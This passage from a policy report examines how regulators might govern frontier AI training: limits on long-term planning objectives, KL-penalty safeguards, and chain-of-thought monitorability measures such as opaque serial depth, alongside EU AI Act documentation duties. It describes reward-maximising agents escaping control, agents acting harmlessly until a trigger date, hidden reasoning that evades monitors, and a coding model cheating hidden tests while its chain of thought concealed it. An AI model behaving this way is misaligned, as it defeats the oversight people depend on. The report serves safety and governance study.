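The meaning of a "step" also varies. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on a training algorithm, describes two common conventions, which treat either each token or the whole response as an action. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens to complete a task. If a step is a token, a γ of 0.9999 gives a horizon of 10,000 tokens, a twentieth of the task. If a step is the whole task, the same γ gives a horizon of 10,000 tasks.

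Some developers use discounting for other purposes. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount applies only to the tokens a model uses for reasoning, to discourage unnecessarily long reasoning. With a γ of 0.9999, a correct answer after 5,000 of these tokens would earn about 61% of the full reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used several discount factors in one training run. A low one worked best for penalising repetition and a higher one for rewarding correct answers. When the researchers lowered the discount factor for correct answers, the model abandoned approaches that didn't quickly seem promising. So γ can affect how long a model persists with an approach, but in these cases only within a single answer.

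An inspector would learn more by asking how long an episode lasts, what produces the reward, and what is the latest event that can change it. Consider two invented systems:

| Setting | Coding assistant | Sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One token | One day |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.99 |
| Effective horizon | Unlimited | 100 days |
| One episode | A repair job of up to six hours | A year of trading |
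| Source of reward | Automatic tests at the end | Each day's profit |
| Latest event that can change the reward | The tests, after six hours at most | The last day of the year |

The coding assistant plans further ahead if we go by the discount factor, but the sales agent does if we go by the last row. The last row is closer to Cohen's argument, because an agent gains nothing by securing rewards that will never count.

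A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a paper by Bengio and others, suggests several signs of danger, of which time is only one. It suggests that training is riskier if the reward depends on outcomes, if those outcomes take longer to arrive, if the system interacts with the world more rapidly, and if more of the world lies between the system and the outcome. A system that takes many actions a second for years and earns reward from a company's share price is at the far end of all four scales. An official could place a proposed training run on each scale by reading its code and its list of tasks.

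### Language models held close to a predictor

Pre-training alone doesn't produce a long-term planner. A model that then goes through reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to classify. In 2024 Cohen called such models an "unholy hybrid". He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, because most of their ability came from imitating people. Developers have since relied much more on RL, so this reason for exempting language models from the ban has weakened.

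Even if a developer is right that its models don't really plan, a company could turn a permitted model into a long-term planner after training, without moving it any closer to a limit on training compute. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes the failures of language-model agents on long tasks to the difference between step-by-step reasoning and planning. In its experiments, adding an explicit planning mechanism improved results across several tasks and models.

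Many developers have relied on another safeguard, which keeps the tuned model close to the original predictor, or base model. The training algorithm maximises

reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ base model)

KL divergence measures how much evidence, on average, an output from the tuned model provides that it came from that model rather than the base model. The weight β sets the size of the penalty. If the base model would almost never do something terrible, the penalty should keep the tuned model from doing it often.

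*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024), a later paper by three of the *Science* article's authors and Marcus Hutter, argues that this safeguard is unreliable for advanced agents. A careful imitator can't be certain what people would do in a new situation, so it has to leave some probability for actions that no person would take. RL can find those actions and make them common, and the penalty is limited because the base model already gave them some probability.

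They prove this for an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that might explain its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Any program that predicts human behaviour well has a longer version with an added instruction to maximise reward after some event that has never happened. The two programs make identical predictions until that event, so no amount of data from before it can separate them. If the extra instruction took only 20 bits, the longer program would keep at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the shorter one's weight. After the event, an RL agent could maximise reward indefinitely and incur a one-off penalty of about 20 bits. A real instruction would need more bits, but the penalty doesn't depend on how well the people in the data behaved.

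More data helps very slowly because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

The researchers also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the base model played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The researchers gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a unit of information) for each conversation, instead of a fixed penalty.

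The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence produced a steady reward. They used most of the budget on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can adopt behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. According to the paper, a teacher probably ignores a student repeatedly in an even smaller share of real conversations. When another model compared transcripts, it rated the untuned teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

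The experiment produced a rude teacher, which is not a catastrophe, and according to the paper, current systems are too weak to show the failure it predicts. The experiment also covered only short conversations and one small task. It still supports the paper's advice to limit the total KL divergence over a whole task instead of the average per token. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agents were silent at least as often, even though the average per token was lower.

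The paper says all cutting-edge language models of its time had this safeguard, but many newer training recipes leave it out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps a model within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and that developers can sometimes drop it when training reasoning models. According to *KTAE* (2025), recent work on mathematical reasoning typically sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also sets β to 0, citing several earlier recipes and the savings in memory and computation. These research papers don't establish what the largest companies do. An inspector could find out by reading the value of β in the training configuration, but a positive value would be only weak evidence of safety.

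### Designs the rule would leave alone

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act like people however good the imitation becomes. He has also proposed a "boxed myopic" agent. It works with a person in a sealed room, and its episode ends before the door can open. Events outside the room can't affect the episode's reward, so the agent has no reason to influence the outside world. Cohen thinks developers could build this, though a sealed room would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

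A third possibility is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible theories about what a person would do and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If their predictions differ too much, it stops and consults someone. In principle, keeping an RL agent close to this imitator restrains the agent at least as well as keeping it close to the trusted person would. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and his co-authors accept that it would limit how far an agent could surpass people.

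Bengio's alternative is a "Scientist AI", which he and others proposed in 2025. One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. The rule would allow it because its training rewards accurate prediction rather than success in carrying out a plan. Bengio also wants to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm.

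This exemption has a loophole. A short script could ask a Scientist AI which of 1,000 plans is most likely to double a company's profits in five years, carry out that plan, and ask again every morning. Together, the script and the Scientist AI meet the definition of a long-term planning agent, so a regulator would have to apply the rule to the systems people assemble as well as the models they train.

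### Limiting actions instead of objectives

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, accepts the warning about long-term planners but would regulate how many actions an agent can take without human intervention. An action is any operation that affects the outside world, such as a call to another program, no matter how much reasoning precedes it. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator would raise the limit to T. If the limit were 1,000, an agent could take 1,000 actions, and then a person would have to intervene before it started a new sequence. For a group of agents working together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

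The agent's own system can record its actions, so an official would not have to interpret a reward or estimate the effect of reasoning at inference. The limit would also apply to a small distilled model. But the limit governs how an agent is used, so the authorities would have to monitor customers as well as developers.

The problem Cohen raises about tests also applies to the evidence for raising the limit. Osogami notes that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date. A thousand safe sequences of 999 actions would be little evidence that such an agent's next sequence would be safe. A company could also pack hundreds of commands into one "action", or have an employee approve each new sequence without reading anything. Osogami acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as one action, and has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without coordination. He presents the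 proposal as a baseline for further research.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes regulating agency itself, but acknowledges that the tools to measure it don't exist. An official could at least start using a count of actions.

### What a ban would cost

In early 2024, most people used language models to answer questions and draft text, so a ban on long-term planners would have affected few products. Leading developers now sell models that work on their own for hours, and they train those models by rewarding completed tasks. A ban could prohibit much of what these companies sell if the legislature counted several hours as "long" and set the resource limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, but it might prohibit almost nothing if "long" meant years.

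Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems, because nobody can precisely define the dangerous ones. Stopping them would be reasonable if the argument from reward were certain, since he is trying to prevent human extinction. But the argument depends on how closely trained networks resemble ideal reward maximisers, and the direct evidence for that is still limited.

Some of the researchers who proposed the ban have also worked on governing the agents that developers do build. Kolt (2026) draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and calls for new infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. Bengio and Russell are on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, whose principles include interruptibility and human oversight. This work does not retract the proposed ban, but such measures would be useful whether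 or not a legislature adopted it.

A regulator can review the training objective before training begins, because the developer has to specify the reward by then. In theory, the objective is more directly connected to loss of control than training compute is, though not to misuse by people. However, an outsider can't read the reward from the finished model, and a company can disguise a long-term planning agent by adding the planning later. A ban would also cover too many harmless systems unless legislators defined "long" narrowly.

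These results favour using the training objective mainly to decide which runs to review. Before a large training run, the developer would report the latest event that could affect any reward, and the regulator would examine the run if that event came more than, say, a month after the agent began. A legislature could ban only agents rewarded for open-ended, real-world results over years, because the argument for a ban is strongest there and fewer existing products would be affected. A coding assistant rewarded after six hours would remain legal, but its ability might carry over to much longer projects, so the regulator would also need capability tests.

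## Rules that keep a model's reasoning readable

Rules that keep a model's reasoning readable would help people notice dangerous aims in time, whereas limits on the training objective are supposed to keep the model from acquiring them. Most leading language models now work through hard problems in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a program can read this text and step in before the model acts. Much of what is known about the break-in at Hugging Face comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

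A model is "monitorable" to the extent that observers can work out what it is doing, including whether it is about to cause harm. Two design decisions affect how much the chain of thought helps them do this. The first is the choice of architecture, which determines how much reasoning the model can do without writing anything down. The second is whether the procedure that assigns rewards during reinforcement learning (RL) is given the chain of thought or only the result.

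The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a norm for each decision. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, and to avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice". The condition "all else equal" weakens the advice considerably because it is rarely met. Developers usually adopt a new architecture because it performs better or costs less. The brief does suggest that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability if that gain made the chain of thought much harder to read.

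### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A standard transformer writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes information through its layers from first to last, in a process called a forward pass. Layers can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Intermediate results can therefore move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but not back down. The first layer can use a result from the last layer only after the model has written a token and read it back in.

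In a single pass, a transformer can do an enormous number of calculations side by side, but it can't do a long series of calculations in which each depends on the one before. Suppose a problem requires applying a complicated formula to a number, then applying it to the result, and so on 10,000 times. If there is no shortcut, a model with 60 layers will run out of layers long before it finishes, so it has to write down intermediate results.

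*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes precise the argument that models need a chain of thought to solve some problems. Under conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, these probably include some planning problems. That matters for safety because the more severe harms would probably require sophisticated planning, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues. The chain of thought is less useful for spotting harms that need little reasoning, as the Forum acknowledges in its brief.

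A developer can reduce a model's need to reason in text by changing its architecture. In a looped transformer, information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses the same layers two or more times before it writes a token. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model that goes through its layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses loops, though the company and its critics disagree about how much this affects the readability of the model's reasoning.

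In latent reasoning designs such as Meta's COCONUT, the model uses its final internal state directly as its next input, without turning it into a token. That state is a long list of numbers, and the model can repeat this for many steps. People often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". Researchers may be able to decode some of it, but nobody can read it like text.

### How to measure reasoning that stays out of sight

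Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network's calculation into very simple operations, such as adding two numbers. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations that doesn't pass through a readable step. Counting layers would be a crude way to compare these designs, because engineers don't agree on what a layer is.

A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output has a depth of 9. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights simultaneously (one step), adds the four products (two steps, because it can add two pairs at once), and applies the function (one step). The output neuron needs one step to multiply and two to add, so the total is 2 + 4 + 3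 = 9.

Adding 8,192 numbers takes only 13 steps, because many pairs can be added at the same time. A developer can therefore make a network much larger without making it much deeper. Google's Gemma 3 models range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that their depth rises only from 4,490 to 11,662 when each model handles the longest text it can.

The same calculation can be arranged in many ways, some with shorter chains than others. The definition uses the arrangement with the shortest chain among those of a reasonable size. Without a size limit, any network would look shallow, because its calculation could be replaced by a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input. Finding the shortest chain is usually impractical, so published figures are upper limits.

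The definition also leaves the user to decide which steps are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a step alone, or looking at what training optimised the step to do. A step that the model learned by imitating human writing should mean roughly what it appears to mean, unless later training has strongly favoured using it differently.

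Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, has turned the second idea into a standard. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call their measure NLS depth, where NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated. A step counts as readable if it meets four conditions:

- In pre-training, the model learned to produce outputs at that step by imitating material people can understand. Code, images and audio count as well as ordinary text.
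- The developer has not added outputs without such a meaning, such as lists of internal numbers or an invented vocabulary.
- The developer has not modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data.
- When training corrects the model's parameters, the corrections do not flow backwards through the token from later steps. The other conditions already imply this, but Sheffield and colleagues state it separately because such corrections are an especially likely way to make text unreadable.

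These conditions are deliberately generous. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, because officials need to apply the standard before training, when there is no chain of thought to look at.

### From 5,160 to 5.2 million

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

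L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token), and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms give the number of rounds of addition in each layer, and the 17 covers smaller sums and simple operations. The formula assumes conventional proportions inside each layer and a model that attends to the whole text.

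For a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), the result is:

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

The table applies the same formula to variations on this model.

| Design | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with a chain of thought of any length up to the limit | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Twice the hidden size | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
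| Twice as many layers | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| Original layers, used twice before each token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| Original model with 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

An ordinary chain of thought doesn't add to the total, because the count restarts at every readable token. It also restarts when a model saves notes as text or when several agents exchange written messages. The count doesn't restart between latent steps, so a thousand of them form a single chain.

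No open-source model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues, who would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The latent design in the table is about 300 times deeper than that ceiling, and it would pass the ceiling on its fourth latent step. A regulator could easily draw a line between such designs and today's models. (The Gemma figures aren't directly comparable with these, because the two papers define a simple operation differently.)

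Loops are harder to distinguish from ordinary growth. The 60-layer model could use its layers three times and still have a depth of only 15,480. Yet Sheffield and colleagues say that doubling the depth through looping is equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. To detect loops, a regulator could compare each model's depth with that of the developer's previous model and ask questions whenever it had doubled.

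### Errors in both directions

NLS depth can make a harmless design look worrying. Sheffield and colleagues found an unusually high depth per layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, and attribute it to a flaw in their definition of depth. The model has long chains of calculations that take very little computing, so they add a lot of depth but presumably little reasoning. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also scores high, but because of a type of layer called Gated DeltaNet, which the researchers consider somewhat concerning. An official who saw only the two scores couldn't tell these cases apart.

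Depth can also understate a change. If a group of deeply recurrent models (models that feed their internal states back to themselves) switched from exchanging text to exchanging internal states, people could no longer read their communication, but the depth measure would not properly reflect that loss.

Some looped designs can vary the number of loops from one problem to the next, so their depth depends partly on how they are deployed. Sheffield and colleagues think the maximum number of loops used in practice is the most important figure to track. A regulator would need to review a stated maximum, much as a drug regulator approves a range of factory settings, and require the developer to return for another review before exceeding it.

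The most serious omission in NLS depth is intentional. It ignores the effects of ordinary post-training, and only for that reason can officials determine it before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. A developer can train a model to do in a single forward pass reasoning that used to take several written steps, which makes the chain of thought less informative but leaves the depth at 5,160. Depth limits how much a model can work out without text, but two models with the same limit may differ greatly in how close they come to it.

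Distillation is a problem here, as it is for compute thresholds. A shallow model trained on the output of a much deeper one might gain abilities it couldn't have learned alone. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies say whether and how they use high-depth models for distillation.

### What Redwood wants companies to disclose

In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* made three requests of AI companies. The requests cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. This standard rises as public models improve, so it avoids becoming outdated as a fixed compute threshold can. Including prototypes would also let outsiders learn about a new architecture while the company could still easily abandon it.

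**Companies would report their architectures' potential for hidden reasoning.** They would regularly publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across these models and basic facts about how their agents communicate, such as whether they share memories that aren't text. An outside evaluator would verify the report. Redwood thinks the evaluator could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false statements. A company could also state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way for both. A regulator could learn a good deal from "twice as deep as Gemma 3 27B" without learning the number of layers.

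Besides or instead of measuring depth, companies could compare a model's performance without a chain of thought with its overall performance. Suppose past improvements that raised a model's overall score by 10 points raised its score without a chain of thought by about 6. If a new architecture raised the overall score by 10 points and the score without a chain of thought by 15, the company would have reason to think the architecture encouraged hidden reasoning.

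**Share evidence about monitorability.** Companies would publish their views on how easy their models are to monitor and how this varies with architecture and training, along with their evidence. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report publicly, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method produces a powerful model with much greater depth.

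**A published policy on risky architectures** would explain which designs a company thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning, how it would identify them, and what evidence would persuade it that such a design was still monitorable. The policy would also explain how the company weighs performance against monitorability and roughly how much it invests in these architectures, for example as a share of research computing and staff.

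The request about architecture would be the easiest for a regulator to turn into a requirement, because it is for a number that companies can calculate early. Interviews seem a weaker form of verification than inspecting the code, but they may still work reasonably well for a new architecture, which many employees would know about. The proposal lets each company decide how much monitorability to give up, so competition could push all of them to give up more, even if every report were accurate.

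### Whether the grader sees the chain of thought

Even when an architecture requires written reasoning, whether the writing is informative also depends on training. During reinforcement learning, the scoring procedure may receive only the model's answer and actions, or the chain of thought as well. If it receives the chain of thought, the developer can reward text that looks careful or penalise text that looks suspicious.

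Developers sometimes have good reasons to train a model on its chain of thought, such as to stop it from switching languages halfway through a problem or to reward each sound step in a proof. But this training may make the reasoning look better without improving the behaviour, and a monitor would then have less evidence of a problem that still existed. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies to be cautious even about mild training on the chain of thought, although it has no effect on NLS depth.

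The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that companies publish internal chains of thought, because publication would pressure them to tidy up the text. For the same reason, a regulator that wanted to read samples would be wise to do so confidentially.

OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading chains of thought during RL, but it has disclosed that it accidentally did so while training several models, including the Instant version of GPT-5.4 and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, though not GPT-5.5. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability, so it has kept the policy and is working to improve its internal processes.

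This episode is mildly reassuring about small amounts of accidental grading, but less so about company policies as a safeguard, since OpenAI had a clear policy and still broke it on several models. A regulator should ask what the developer intends its graders to receive and how it checks what they actually receive. An automatic test could inspect each input to the graders and stop the run if it contained any of the chain of thought.

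The rule would also have to cover models that the public never sees. Some developers of open models train specialist models, for instance in mathematics or in using software, and then distil them into the final model. Their published descriptions don't always make clear what pressure they put on the chain of thought at each stage. A developer could truthfully say that it never graded the final model's reasoning even if it had graded every specialist's reasoning.

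### Pressure from rewards that never see the text

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader removes the most direct pressure on it, but some pressure remains. A reward based only on the answer still changes the chain of thought, because the same parameters produce both. "Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought" (Drori et al., 2025) reports that this can make the reasoning harder to read.

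An experiment with length penalties shows how this can happen. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. The reward depended only on correctness and length. A separate language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it includes all the reasoning needed for the answer). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a chain rated 3 for coverage and 4 for legibility scores about 3.46, while one rated 0 for coverage scores 0 however legible it is.

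| Test | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The declines are modest, but they appeared quickly and on all three tests, even though the researchers trained the model only on science questions. Shorter reasoning costs less to run, so every developer has a commercial reason to train models to produce it.

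Earlier evidence from OpenAI was more encouraging about RL in general. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor and that RL did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale then in use. The study followed two of OpenAI's training runs, for GPT-5.1 and o3. But the overall finding was an average, and on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. This is consistent with the length-penalty experiment and suggests that an inspector should look at results for individual tasks.

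Outsiders can now repeat some of these measurements. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., April 2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and the code for its main metric. A common test makes it harder for a company to choose whichever measure its latest model scores best on, though running the test properly still requires access to the full chain of thought.

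### Four influences in OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the effects of pre-training, architecture, RL and training data generated by other models. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The study measures monitorability indirectly, through two proxies. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought (CoT). CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought. A high value on either is a warning sign, because a model with high no-CoT capability may leave more of its reasoning unwritten, and one with high controllability could in principle shape what it writes.

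Lowering the base model's perplexity, so that it predicts text better, improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to the architecture. RL and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls these proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

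The finding about perplexity is a particular problem for a rule about architecture, because developers lower perplexity whenever they make pre-training more effective. A company could keep the same architecture, with the same opaque serial depth, and still produce a model that needs less written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this relationship between perplexity and written reasoning, and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their base models' perplexity alongside the length of task each can complete without a chain of thought. Adding this to Redwood's requests would be useful because it would show how much of the change in a model's need for written reasoning was due to better pre-training and how much to the architecture.

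In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers studied how well models can control their own reasoning, using more than 14,000 tasks. In a typical task, the model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. The same models followed between 37.8% and 69.3% of such instructions in their final answers. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, noted its mistake and then used it four more times.

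In those experiments, RL with automatically checked answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. By November, OpenAI was reporting that RL can increase controllability. The two results could both be right, since the effect may depend on the tasks, the rewards or the starting model. But a regulator couldn't tell from the amount of RL alone whether a model's reasoning will remain trustworthy.

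It is also unclear how much controllability matters. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at avoiding monitoring. No-CoT capability seems a better proxy for a regulator than controllability because it directly measures how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Another relevant decision is how to divide computing power between model size and reasoning length. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found in earlier research that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power to get the same results. A company that handles millions of requests would pay for that extra computing every day, while the safety benefit would be hard to see.

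### Training readability back in

Anwar and colleagues are more optimistic. They damaged the chain of thought with the length penalty, then tried to repair it by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's own answer. Their method needs no examples of bad behaviour and no monitor.

For each question, the model produces several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The training program then calculates how probable each answer is after its own chain of thought, and compares this with its average probability across all the chains for that question:

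reward = (1 / length of answer) × [log P(answer given its own chain) − log(average P(answer given each chain))]

Suppose there are four chains, and one leads to the one-token answer "B". The model gives "B" a probability of 0.80 after that chain and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.80 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the chain had nothing to do with the answer, the probability of "B" might be 0.25 after all four, and the reward would be zero.

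Two additions make the method safer. The program gives no extra reward for differences among the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. The program also penalises the model if its answer after a given chain changes too much. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving its words a private meaning, which would make the text more informative to the model but not to people.

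The method only partly restored monitorability in the model that had learned to reason briefly. On the science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while preserving 80.2% of the reduction in length. That would bring the score back from 3.48 to about 3.66. It recovered 42.4% on general knowledge and only 23.6% on competition mathematics. According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers "most or all" of the loss across its experiments, but for this model it recovered more than half only on the science questions.

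A second experiment used a small coding model that often cheated by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Because it had earlier been trained against a monitor, its chain of thought showed little sign of this cheating.

| | Solutions that cheat | Solutions that really work | Cheating the monitor flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
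| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The penalty would cut unnoticed cheats from about 850 to about 170 per 1,000 solutions. Most of this improvement comes from the model cheating less, and the monitor still misses more than 60% of the cheating that remains. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict on three benchmarks, in models whose chains of thought nobody had deliberately damaged.

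These are good results for a new method, but they come from models well below the frontier, and in the length experiment another language model judged what people could understand. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its chain of thought. In one check on the science questions, they found no meaningful change in controllability after adjusting for length.

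The work also complicates a ban on grading the chain of thought. The method leaves out the grader but still applies a reward to the chain-of-thought tokens. A law against all rewards based on the chain of thought would prohibit this repair, but exempting anything meant to improve readability would make the law easy to abuse. The Frontier Model Forum leaves room for similar exceptions, because it accepts that supervising individual reasoning steps might be worth some loss of monitorability.

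### Depth as a trigger, grading as a reporting duty

Opaque serial depth is a good candidate for a review trigger. Officials can get the figure before training. A threshold of about 34,000 would probably catch no current model, but a design that used latent reasoning extensively would exceed it many times over. A company would struggle to hide a new architecture from its own engineers, and abandoning the architecture to avoid review would usually mean losing some performance or efficiency. The definition should also work for architectures not yet invented, because it refers to chains of calculations instead of particular components.

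Depth does worse on the test about harm, because it measures only how much reasoning could go unseen, and a deep model with no dangerous abilities may be safe. It also captures little of the gradual loss of readability that comes from better pre-training and shorter chains of thought. A regulator should therefore also test what each new model can do without a chain of thought, even though this is possible only after some training. If better interpretability methods eventually show what a model is computing, the regulator could relax both requirements.

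Grading the chain of thought is less suitable as a trigger. Developers know before a run what their graders will see, but an outsider can't tell from the finished model, and the effect of small amounts of grading is uncertain. A strict ban could also block useful repairs. A better rule would require developers to record every reward that depends on the chain of thought, including length penalties and rewards used in training specialist models, and to report accidental grading when they find it. The regulator could then compare these records with changes in monitorability from one model to the next. Over several models, this would give better evidence than anyone has now about which rewards reduce monitorability most.

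## Asking developers to name and defend their own design choices

A regulator could ask each developer which of its design decisions matter most for safety, and require the developer to defend them. By contrast, a regulator that sets a compute threshold, limits the training objective or measures opaque serial depth has already decided which facts matter. Developers know more about their models than any official does, and their answers could cover a training method that nobody outside the company has heard of. The European Union already requires a modest version of this approach.

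### The file that EU law requires

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". As adopted in 2024, the annex also requires the developer to explain what the model is designed to optimise for. The annex doesn't define "key", so the developer decides which choices to describe.

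The developer has to send this file only if the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, or a national authority requests it, and these authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of information, and the public gets only a summary of the content used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt if their parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose systemic risk.

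A developer can show that it complies by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose transparency chapter includes a documentation form. The form recommends about 20 words on the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. An official who read only that description couldn't tell whether the model is a looped transformer. Another entry covers the key design specifications and the reasons for them.

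For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Annex IV of the Act also requires developers to record the trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. A question about trade-offs would improve Annex XI, because an official can often learn more from the option a company rejected than from a description of the one it chose. The Commission can amend Annex XI as technology changes, without a new law.

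The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds requirements that apply only to models posing systemic risk. Its signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods to manage that risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report that describes the model's architecture and training and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report also states the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so officials know what changes to watch for. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories have less administrative work than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

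The AI Office receives the model report without having to ask for it, unlike the Annex XI file. But the report arrives shortly before release, too late to change the reward or the architecture easily.

### How a safety case works

A model report that explains why risks are acceptable is close to a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to demonstrate safety by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to think through the hazards of their own systems. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

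Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP:

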